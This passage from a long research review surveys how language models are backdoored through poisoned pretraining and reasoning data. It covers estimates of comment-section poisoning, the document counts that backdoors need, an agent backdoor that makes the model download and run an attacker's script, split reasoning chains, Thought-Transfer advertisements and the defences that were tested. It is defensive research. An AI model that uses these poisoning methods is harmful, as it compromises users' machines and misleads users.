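The last column covers the order that Balesni and colleagues did not test, in which a model must get from a familiar product to a planted claim about its maker. OLMo-7B could do this, though less well than in the other order, and it only had to rank the answer near the top of a list, which is easier than producing it unprompted.

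Feng and colleagues propose that a model builds its downstream components when it reads a consequence of a fact it already knows, because it can then predict the text by retrieving that fact and working from it. To test this, they invented a rule linking cities to animals and taught it through examples about 80 people. Some examples linked a person to a city, and others linked the same person to that city's animal. If the model learned the cities first, or both kinds of example together, it could later apply the rule to new people. If it learned the animals first, it did much worse, although it had learned the same statements.

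The researchers also isolated the parameter changes made while the model learned about the animals, and added them to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The correct animal for the new city rose from an average rank of 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that used parameters from a model trained only on the animals, the correct animal rose only to 8.38. The transferred changes therefore contained much of the rule, as well as some memorised answers.

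Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved a related result about training order for a small transformer-like model. If the model first learns what two things have in common and then learns a further property of one, it extends that property to the other. If it learns them in the reverse order, it can fit the same data without extending the property. Training on both kinds of data mixed together, as in pretraining, worked in both studies. Order would matter more to an attacker who put part of the poison in a later fine-tuning dataset.

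### Which existing knowledge a model can build on

A model can know something without being able to use it to learn something else. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned an arbitrary label to each answer, for example "crab" for every place in Europe. They fine-tuned models on some places and their labels, presented as details from a novel, without mentioning continents. Then they asked the models for the labels of places they had left out.

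Success depended heavily on how the model represented the relation before fine-tuning. The researchers trained a linear probe to read the continent from the model's internal activity. The probe's accuracy correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations in each of 11 models. The model's ability to state the original facts correlated less strongly with success, at 0.63 to 0.74.

This could help an attacker hide more than Huang and colleagues' design does. Their training data included the city each person lived in, but Mehri and Schütze's did not include the shared property, because the model already knew it. An attacker might describe some members of a familiar group, without naming the group or the target, and leave the model to extend the description to the target. Mehri and Schütze used harmless labels, at least four examples of each and 20 passes through the data, so their results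 do not show how well this would work for harmful behaviour in a large pretraining corpus.

### What is missing when both facts are new

Extractive structures alone do not explain why models fail to join two new facts. If training stores each fact in both early and late layers, the model should be able to look up one and then the other. Balesni and colleagues forced the two facts into layers in the right order, and their model still did no better than chance.

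In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) used Huang and colleagues' mathematics to explain the failure. In the language example, "Paris" and "French" are both answers to questions about Alice, so her column connects them. In a chain such as Russ → Hay → Showing, nothing in the training data connects "Hay" as an answer with "Hay" as part of a question. Balesni and colleagues had suspected this mismatch. Lin and colleagues proved that a one-layer model trained only on the separate facts gets the combined question wrong, even after learning both facts.

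Lin and colleagues then added examples in which the model sees the middle entity and has to repeat it, which they call an identity bridge. They proved that the one-layer model answers correctly with these examples. The repetition connects the two roles of "Hay", and the preference for a low nuclear norm then links Russ directly to Showing. They call this a shortcut because the model does not work through the steps. In larger transformers, accuracy was nearly perfect when each starting entity had only one possible chain, but fell steadily as the number of chains per entity increased to nine.

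Pretrained models can already repeat a name, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this gives them a partial bridge. This ability can't be enough by itself, or Balesni and colleagues' models would have done better. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) points to another requirement, because even after practice with two-hop questions, its models could use a new fact for the first step but not for the second. An attacker could easily publish pages that mention the middle entity in both roles. But Lin and colleagues' bridge examples contained only the repeated entity, so it is unclear whether ordinary prose would have the same effect.

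## Planting a backdoor in pretraining with ordinary prose

Most of the researchers discussed so far put their documents directly into the training data. An outsider attacking a commercial model would have to post the documents on the web and wait for a crawler to collect them. The text would then have to pass the developer's filters, and its effect would have to last through post-training. No study described here tests the whole process, but by late 2026 researchers had tested most of the stages separately.

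### From a comment section to a training corpus

An attacker who can't edit a website may still be able to comment on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a pretraining corpus. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

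The second and third apply only to what got through the stage before.

To estimate the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Working on the archived copies rather than the live sites, they replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through software that developers use to extract text. About 72% of the planted comments survived extraction.

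The last stage, which used the filters from the openly published training dataset Dolma 3, removed far more. Only 28.8% of the pages passed its general rules, such as those on length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter, leaving 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives an overall chance of about 0.13%.

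At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of these have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The true number is probably higher, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account, and moderators and spam filters would delete some of the comments. Other developers use different filters.

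The content of the comment made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly improve their chances. The filters score the page as a whole, so a comment on a good article is more likely to pass.

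Advertisements were useless to an attacker. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because the advertisements load only when someone opens the page in a browser.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages as cleaner prose before training. The researchers tested this on several kinds of poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the rewritten documents and a rare trigger string in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Attackers therefore have another reason to write ordinary prose, although the researchers did not test sentences in which an exact command or web address has to survive.

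### The first poisoned pretraining runs

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison in the pretraining corpus would affect the finished model. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to imitate good responses, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which taught them to favour the better of two responses.

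Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. When the trigger was present, some models answered every prompt with gibberish, and others repeated their prompt, which could expose private instructions. The attack with no trigger shifted the models' preferences between products and their answers to factual comparisons. The gibberish attack still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens.

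The attack that failed tried to make models comply with harmful requests. It was the attack most similar to the fraud example of Anwar and colleagues. After post-training, the poisoned models did not consistently give unsafe answers more often than clean ones. Their answers to requests containing the trigger did change, but often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, so the failure doesn't show that a stronger model would resist the attack.

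A dose of 0.1% also requires a lot of text, a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues thought this was practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their dataset, so someone who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia could reach about 0.27% of the whole. But Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Document shares and token shares are not directly comparable, but an attacker relying on Wikipedia alone would probably fall far short of 0.1% in a corpus like that.

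### How many documents a simple backdoor needs

The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues challenged the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make attacks harder as developers trained on more data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Including some additional runs on more or less text, they trained 72 models.

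They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the text has visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack didn't work with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training a half-finished model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on mattered much more than their share. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

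A possible reason the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. If so, attacks get easier as corpora grow, because there are more places to plant the same few hundred documents.

However, the result covers a narrow kind of attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived post-training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents, noting that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data and that frontier models are much larger than the ones tested.

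For the same reason, 6,300 comments is not the number needed to plant a working backdoor. The poisoned documents behind the figure of 250 averaged 1,680 tokens and contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, while the planted comments were a sentence or two long. A developer who rewrote web pages before training would also have removed nearly all the gibberish.

### A command instead of gibberish

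In Hu and colleagues' attack, the trigger makes the poisoned agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's computer. The model memorises one fixed command, but the attacker can replace the script at any time, even after the model is released, to change what the attack does.

The researchers built their agents from Qwen3, an open model design, in sizes of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a dataset of filtered web text, with poison making up 0.1%. They added the poison after the filtering, the stage at which the estimate for comment sections ends.

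Each model then went through post-training on clean data:

1. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks and half general, plus 15,000 safe responses to sensitive requests.
2. DPO used 9,369 pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer the safer one.
3. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check. The method, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones.

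They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual punctuation, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a log file. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name. People at that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need access to the agent once it was in use. This trigger would also be hard to remove from the input, since the agent needs the path to do its job.

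The researchers compared declarative poison with demonstration poison for each trigger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the documents, which covered 500 topics in each of 20 areas of computing. The declarative documents came in 50 styles, such as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages, and stated the rule as a routine technical detail. The demonstrations were conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The researchers formatted these conversations with 32 public chat templates, none of which matched the one they later used in post-training. The full dose of declarative poison was roughly 500,000 documents.

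### How often the agents ran the command

The researchers wrote about 1,000 test requests for each trigger and had the agent respond to each one 32 times. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. "Any of 32" is the share of requests for which the command appeared in at least one response, and "single" is the share of all responses in which it appeared.

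| Trigger | Parameters | Declarative, any of 32 | Declarative, single | Demonstration, any of 32 | Demonstration, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Company path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Company path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
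| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the rate over 32 attempts because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-attempt rate is a better guide to the risk for a user making one request. The 4-billion-parameter agent was badly compromised by either measure when the trigger was a company path, writing the attacker's command about half the time.

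The rare string was much less reliable, producing the command in 1.8% of single attempts. If the command had been equally likely on every request, around 40% of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated on a small set of requests. Retrying the same request would therefore help an attacker less than the single-attempt rate suggests.

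The difference between the triggers may be partly due to the test requests. Requests with a company path asked for help setting something up, and running an installation script is a plausible response to that. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything, so the command was always out of place. The rare string might have worked better in a setup request.

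Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in random starting conditions. With the company path, rates over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents. The 4-billion-parameter agents were more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%, but their single-attempt rates still ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%.

The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the output contained the command, without running it. A language model checked a sample of the outputs from declarative poison and judged that 98.5% of the commands triggered by a company path, and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string, would have worked.

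### What normal testing would show

The poisoned agents almost never wrote the command without a trigger. After post-training, they never wrote it in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the researchers took the requests written for the rare string and removed the trigger, the agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Agents trained without poison never wrote it, with or without a trigger.

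The controls did not include setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how specific the backdoor was to the original name. If the agent also ran the command for similar paths, more users would be at risk, but a developer would also be more likely to discover the behaviour by accident.

Company paths that appeared nowhere in the poison also triggered the backdoor. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest agents wrote the command for 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poison, over 32 attempts. They had evidently learned to respond to the company's name rather than to memorised paths. An attacker would therefore not need to know how the company organises its files.

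Ordinary measures of ability would not have revealed the backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents and the clean one were about equally poor at writing shell commands. About 12% of their commands exactly matched the reference answer.

### Why post-training did not remove the backdoor

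The backdoor was usually hard to see right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned to respond to requests in the agent's format. Supervised fine-tuning taught them that format, and the backdoor became visible. For the largest agents with a company path, the rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, reinforcement learning lowered the rate from 13.8% to 10.5%.

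A developer who tested for the backdoor right after pretraining, but not later, might have missed it. Of the three largest models trained on declarative poison about company paths, one wrote the command for 85.0% of requests at that stage and another for only 1.3%. All three wrote it for more than 80% of requests once they had learned to act as agents.

Hu and colleagues hypothesize that declarative poison survived so much better because a description gives the model a belief about what a situation requires, while a demonstration teaches it to answer a certain kind of message with a certain reply. Clean post-training contains many similar messages with good replies, which would overwrite the demonstrated pattern, but it would not change the belief. The model could then still act on that belief in a format it did not see during pretraining.

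This fits other researchers' results with synthetic document fine-tuning, where models kept implanted claims under pressure and used them in practical tasks. But Hu and colleagues measured only whether the command appeared. Asking the agents whether the rule was true, or whether they would recommend the command to someone else, might have distinguished a belief from a habit.

A simpler explanation starts from the fact that the declarative documents and the demonstrations both put the command close to the trigger, so a model could learn from either that one tends to follow the other. That association alone can't explain the gap, but the demonstrations came in only 20 styles, all of them chats. The models may have learned to predict the command only inside those 32 templates, while the descriptions taught them to predict it almost anywhere. Berglund and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues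 had both found that varied text helps a model use the information in it.

Earlier experiments also show that neither kind of poison behaves consistently. Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations in the wrong chat templates, and three of their four attacks survived. Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels from their planted questions and answers to make the text read more like ordinary prose. In their largest model, supervised fine-tuning removed the effect of this unlabelled version, but a version labelled as a chat kept a small effect. This result doesn't contradict the belief hypothesis, because the unlabelled text still gave examples of the desired answer without stating any rule. But it shows that looking like ordinary prose is not enough to make poison last.

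### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Each increase in size made the agents more vulnerable to declarative poison. Models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, and therefore on the same amount of poison, so the larger models either learned more from it or kept more of it through post-training. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, since the trend showed no sign of levelling off, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

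Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over a competitor, then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring that brand. With 0.1% poison in chat format, the smallest model favoured the brand 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest 19.0 points. After supervised fine-tuning, the shift fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

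The larger models in that experiment had even been trained on more poison, because the researchers kept its share constant while increasing the amount of text. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. One measured a mild preference and the other a specific command, and the preference experiment had no declarative poison. Post-training may remove a general preference more easily than a response to a particular cue. The trend towards greater vulnerability therefore does not hold for all poison.

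### How little poison is enough

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses of declarative poison, though they could afford only one training run for each. These are some of the results after post-training, with 32 attempts per request:

| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Requests with the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
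| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Company path | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | Company path | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% |

The run with 2,500 documents has attracted attention because they make up only 0.0005% of the corpus. With the trigger present, the agent wrote the command at least once for 14 of the 1,000 requests (1.4%), and in about 22 of 32,000 individual attempts (0.07%). It never wrote the command for the same requests without the trigger, so the effect looks real but small.

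Scores do not rise steadily with the number of documents. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored slightly lower with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which the researchers attribute to noise. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent scored 20.8% with 50,000 documents, although agents of that size had averaged only 4.0% with about ten times as many in a larger corpus. Single runs vary too much for these figures to establish a minimum dose.

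All five runs with 250 documents scored 0.0%, including one with the largest model and a company path, so the number that is enough for a gibberish payload was not enough here. This payload was more complicated and these models had also been through post-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of those two differences. No run tested the most effective version of the attack, which combines the largest model with a company path, at any dose between 250 documents and the full 500,000. The amount of poison it requires could lie anywhere in that range.

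If a comment worked as well as a whole document, the estimate for comment sections implies that an attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments to get 2,500 into a corpus, and nearly 13 million to get 500,000 in. Someone running automated accounts could post 63,000. Posting 13 million would take a very large spam campaign, though the attacker could also publish whole documents on their own websites.

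### How much of the 2024 question this answers

Anwar and colleagues asked whether descriptions alone, placed in pretraining data, could create arbitrary vulnerabilities. Hu and colleagues come closer to answering this than anyone before them, by showing that descriptions can create at least one serious vulnerability. Their declarative poison entered only at pretraining and did not show an agent carrying out the attack, yet it led to a harmful action after three stages of clean post-training.

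One fixed command is still far from "arbitrary". Developers often install software by running a script straight from the web, so post-training gives an agent little reason to avoid doing so, but it explicitly teaches models to refuse to help with fraud. The nearest evidence on whether poisoning can overcome such refusals comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tried to use demonstrations to make models comply with harmful requests and failed. None of these experiments tested whether descriptions would work instead.

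The descriptions also contained the payload word for word, so the agents only had to reproduce a fixed string, as Quokka did. Hu and colleagues note that they did not test commands that adapt to the user's system, or a coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. Such behaviour would be harder to plant as a memorised string and harder to catch by checking the agent's commands.

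Each document stated the complete rule, so the models did not have to combine facts either. A developer who found one document could find the rest by searching for the attacker's web address, which appeared in all of them.

To hide the rule, an attacker might publish some pages saying that the company's files require a certain invented installer and others giving the installer's command. Because both facts would be new to the model, the agent would struggle to combine them unless it reasoned in writing. Hu and colleagues note that they have not demonstrated triggers that depend on combining information.

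## Splitting poison across reasoning examples

Models that write out their reasoning can combine new facts that they cannot combine internally, because each written step puts a stored association into the context for the next step to use. An attacker could exploit this by teaching a model to go from A to B in one training example and from B to C in another, then waiting for it to reason from A to C in writing.

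This attack differs from strict out-of-context reasoning because the model writes out the steps, although it still learns each association in training. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* and note a second difference from earlier experiments, in which models combined consistent facts to answer one coherent question. Their attack requires the model to move between unrelated problems because of false claims that the problems are equivalent, which they consider much harder.

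### Poisoning only the written steps

Developers often teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on examples that contain a question, a long chain of thought and a final answer. Foerster and colleagues altered only the chain of thought. Questions and answers are fairly easy to check, but the reasoning can run to 20,000 tokens and ordinarily contains many mistakes and abandoned approaches, which make a poisoned step hard to spot. The attacker would upload the poisoned examples, or a model already trained on them, to a public site for others to download. The trigger is the problem itself, however the user words it, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's prompts.

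The main experiment used four problems, each asking for the remainder when a product is divided by 1,000. The products were:

- *x*!, or all the whole numbers from 1 to *x*;
- the first *x* Fibonacci numbers;
- the first *x* Lucas numbers, which follow the Fibonacci rule from a different start;
- the first *x* Mersenne numbers, each one less than a power of 2.

To make a poisoned example, the researchers had a clean model start on one problem and cut its reasoning off after a few sentences. They added a sentence claiming that the problem was equivalent to the next one on the list, then the full reasoning for that next problem. The final answer was still correct for the original problem. Each poisoned example contained only one link, which connected factorials to Fibonacci numbers, Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, or Lucas to Mersenne numbers. The researchers hoped that a model asked about a factorial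 would follow all three links and end up working on Mersenne numbers.

A simpler version, which inserted only the sentence claiming equivalence and left out the second problem's reasoning, had no effect with up to 40 examples per link, even with 50 different wordings. The training examples had to include reasoning that moved to the second problem, so each link was demonstration poison and the model had to infer only the chain.

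### Single links but few chains

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus the poisoned ones. With 70 examples per link, there were 210 poisoned examples, or 17.4% of the data. They then asked the model 100 questions about each of the four problems, using values of *x* that were not in the training data. They counted a jump only if the reasoning ended on the other problem.

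| Poisoned examples per link | Factorial → Fibonacci | Fibonacci → Lucas | Lucas → Mersenne | Factorial → Lucas (two links) | Fibonacci → Mersenne (two links) | Factorial → Mersenne (three links) | Final answers poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 24% | 30% | 22% | 9% | 3% | 3% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 74% | 65% | 71% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 11.75% |
| 70 | 80% | 79% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

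More poison made single links much more reliable but did not make chains more common. At the highest dose, the model moved from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers 79% of the time when the user asked about Fibonacci numbers. When a factorial question had led it to Fibonacci numbers, it went on to Lucas numbers in only about 3 of 83 cases. Having the second problem in its context was evidently not enough to trigger the next link.

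The design of the examples may explain this. Each one showed a single jump followed by a complete solution, so it also taught the model to finish after one jump. Balesni and colleagues' models did join new facts in writing, but they had been trained on written examples that joined two facts. Foerster and colleagues included no examples with two jumps in a row, and did not test whether a few would have helped.

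Two sets of programming problems gave similar results. With 70 examples per link, single links appeared in 23% to 52% of reasoning traces, two-link jumps in at most 5% and three-link jumps in at most 3%. The final answer was poisoned in 9.25% of cases for one set and 8.25% for the other.

Even single links rarely affected the final answer. In the main experiment, about 64% of traces ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of final answers were about a problem other than the one asked. Typically, the model solved the wrong problem at length and then answered the right one. It gave the correct value 68% of the time, compared with 73% at the lowest dose, where it never jumped. That comparison slightly overstates its recovery, because for any *x* of 15 or more, the factorial and the Fibonacci product are both multiples of 1,000, so the answer is 0 whichever problem the model solves.

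### Whether the model corrects itself

Foerster and colleagues offer two reasons why the poison so rarely reached the answer. One is that reasoning models detect a bad step and recover from it as they continue reasoning.

Their own traces contain little sign of this. With the most poison, only 17 of 680 traces contained explicit debate about the false equivalence. One of them switched back and forth between factorials and Fibonacci numbers, suggested that the question might have been badly translated from Chinese, and then solved the wrong problem. The model also sometimes ignored a link or returned to the original problem without comment. But the researchers did not count those traces as jumps, so such recoveries cannot explain why answers stayed clean after the reasoning ended on the wrong problem.

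Reasoning models can recover from some disturbances. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open models had all solved and interrupted each model's reasoning partway through. They inserted, for example, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of some unrelated reasoning, then let the model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger models did so more reliably.

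Expressions of doubt, such as "wait", became much more common just after an interruption. Paraphrasing the reasoning while keeping its content the same roughly halved these expressions and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. An attacker might therefore do better to write poisoned reasoning in a confident tone.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got much worse results from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted unhelpful reasoning at the start of each model's own reasoning. Some of it solved a slightly different question from the one asked, much like in Foerster and colleagues' attack. The models could usually tell that such reasoning was unhelpful when asked to judge it, but they often followed it when it appeared as their own. The largest drop in accuracy, across all the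 types of unhelpful reasoning tested, was 92% of the original level.

The two results are compatible. Von Recum and colleagues mostly disturbed one step of otherwise sound reasoning, while Yang and colleagues sometimes supplied an entire solution to the wrong question. A poisoned model that switches from a factorial problem to a Fibonacci problem and works through it to the end is closer to the second case. Unlike the models in either study, it has also learned from its training examples that the switch is normal. Models can correct their own reasoning, but these experiments give little reason to rely on that ability when training has made the switch habitual.

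### Whether the written reasoning controls the answer

The other proposed reason is that the written reasoning only weakly influences the answer. Foerster and colleagues saw signs of this in traces with extra copies of the special markers that open the reasoning and the answer. The model often switched to a different problem when it reached one of these markers. The researchers suggest that the model had associated the poisoned logic with the reasoning marker and the correct logic with the answer marker.

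They also added their own marker, a short string of random characters, where the second problem's reasoning began. When they also put this string at the start of the answers in the poisoned examples, the share of poisoned final answers rose from 14% to 19.25%. This supports the idea that such markers act as switches. But it makes the attack less stealthy, because the answers are no longer untouched and a filter could search for the repeated string.

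As further support, they cite experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out 59% of the time. Those experiments show that something missing from the reasoning can influence an answer, but Foerster and colleagues' result requires that something present in the reasoning not influence it.

Written reasoning often strongly influences the answers of unpoisoned models. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. When the researchers inserted a thought about avoiding that item into the models' reasoning, the share of lists containing it fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and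 the reason given. These questions have no single right answer, which may make models easier to sway, but wrong reasoning also led Yang and colleagues' models to wrong answers in mathematics and science.

The weak connection therefore probably comes from the attack itself. In every poisoned example, the reasoning turns to another problem, and the final answer ignores that part of the reasoning. The clean answers hide the poison from a reviewer, but Foerster and colleagues concede that this pattern should also teach the model to disregard the poisoned part.

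Other training experiments show how readily models learn to give correct answers after irrelevant or wrong reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models with 500 million parameters to find the shortest path through a maze. Some learned from records of a search algorithm solving each maze, and others from records for different mazes. Both sets of training examples included the correct path, and the models performed about equally well. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models did better after training on incorrect reasoning with correct answers than after training on correct reasoning.

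Another test by Foerster and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They poisoned the final answers in the examples for the last link but left the answers for the other two links clean. The model then gave poisoned answers to 84% of questions on the last link, while the rate for the other two stayed at about 14%. It had learned what to answer for each problem rather than a general habit of following its reasoning. An attacker who accepted the risk of visibly wrong answers could apparently get around much of the robustness that the study reports.

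### An advertisement inside a chemistry problem

*Thought-Transfer* by Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) shares four authors with that study and reaches a more alarming conclusion. Its attack also leaves questions and final answers unchanged, but it aims to affect the model's answers on subjects that the training questions don't cover.

In this threat model, the attacker publishes a good reasoning dataset with a few altered examples. People use it because it improves their models. One real reasoning dataset has about 76,000 downloads a month. The attacker knows roughly what users will ask about, but does not know which model the victim will train, what settings they will use, or what further training will follow.

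The attacker prepares the poison in three steps:

1. Choose some ordinary training examples, such as organic chemistry problems, to act as carriers.
2. Have a reasoning model answer questions on the target subject, such as online privacy, while working in the unwanted content. Keep its reasoning.
3. Combine that reasoning with the carrier's reasoning, keeping the carrier's question and correct answer.

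In the last step, the researchers either joined the two pieces with a short linking phrase or had a language model blend them. One blended example starts with reasoning about a chemical reaction, compares choosing reagents carefully to protecting research data, recommends a VPN service, and then returns to the chemistry.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B Instruct on 1,000 examples, of which 10 were poisoned. For the programming attack, they used 20,000 examples with 200 poisoned. They then asked 100 new questions on the target subject. These are the results with blended reasoning:

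| Carrier examples | Intended behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | Recommend an invented chemistry textbook | 79% |
| Organic chemistry | Claim that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | 43% |
| Organic chemistry | Recommend a particular VPN service | 69% |
| Organic chemistry | Exaggerate the anonymity that VPNs provide | 22% |
| Assorted programming tasks | Import an unverified library in web-scraping code | 98% |

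The original model did none of these things. In the two attacks that used chemistry carriers to target chemistry questions, the poisoned model never showed the behaviour on unrelated subjects. The programming result is the most worrying, because an attacker could publish malicious software under the library's name and wait for users to run the generated code.

The model trained with the VPN advertisement also scored higher than the original on three standard tests. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on a set of mathematics problems and from 39.4% to 51.0% on graduate-level science questions. These gains come from training on reasoning examples in general, not from the poison, but a user who compared only the scores would have a reason to adopt the dataset.

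The attack succeeded more often on larger models across the four sizes the researchers tried, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. The textbook recommendation appeared about 80% of the time regardless of the token limit. The false claim about aromatic molecules succeeded 12% less often as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but its success recovered at 4,096 and above. The model seems to have begun correcting itself and then reasoned its way back to the error.

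### The defences that researchers tried

Chaudhari and colleagues first tested whether later training would remove the behaviour. Further fine-tuning on an equal amount of clean data lowered the success rate only from 81% to 80%. They had the resources to test DPO only on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning. Two passes lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but also lowered the model's mathematics score from 63.8% to 51.2%. The pairs were unrelated to the planted behaviour, so a developer who knew what to target might do better.

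They then tried to find the poisoned examples before training. Filtering by perplexity was worse than removing examples at random, since a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. They next had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each example for inconsistencies and irrelevant digressions. A cutoff that discarded 14% of clean examples caught 41% of the poisoned examples joined with a linking phrase but only 18% of the blended ones. Blended poison was easier to detect when the carrier and the target belonged to different subjects.

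Foerster and colleagues had a similar problem when they used DeepSeek-R1 to check examples. It flagged 98.6% of the poisoned examples in the factorial set and about two-thirds of those in the two programming sets. But it also flagged 43.9% of ordinary examples, which often contain false starts and errors.

Both filters looked for inconsistency in general. A reviewer who read one of the chemistry examples closely would have found an advertisement for a VPN. Unlike the half-facts about the invented island and its currency, each poisoned example in *Thought-Transfer* contains all of the unwanted content.

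### Why the verdicts differ

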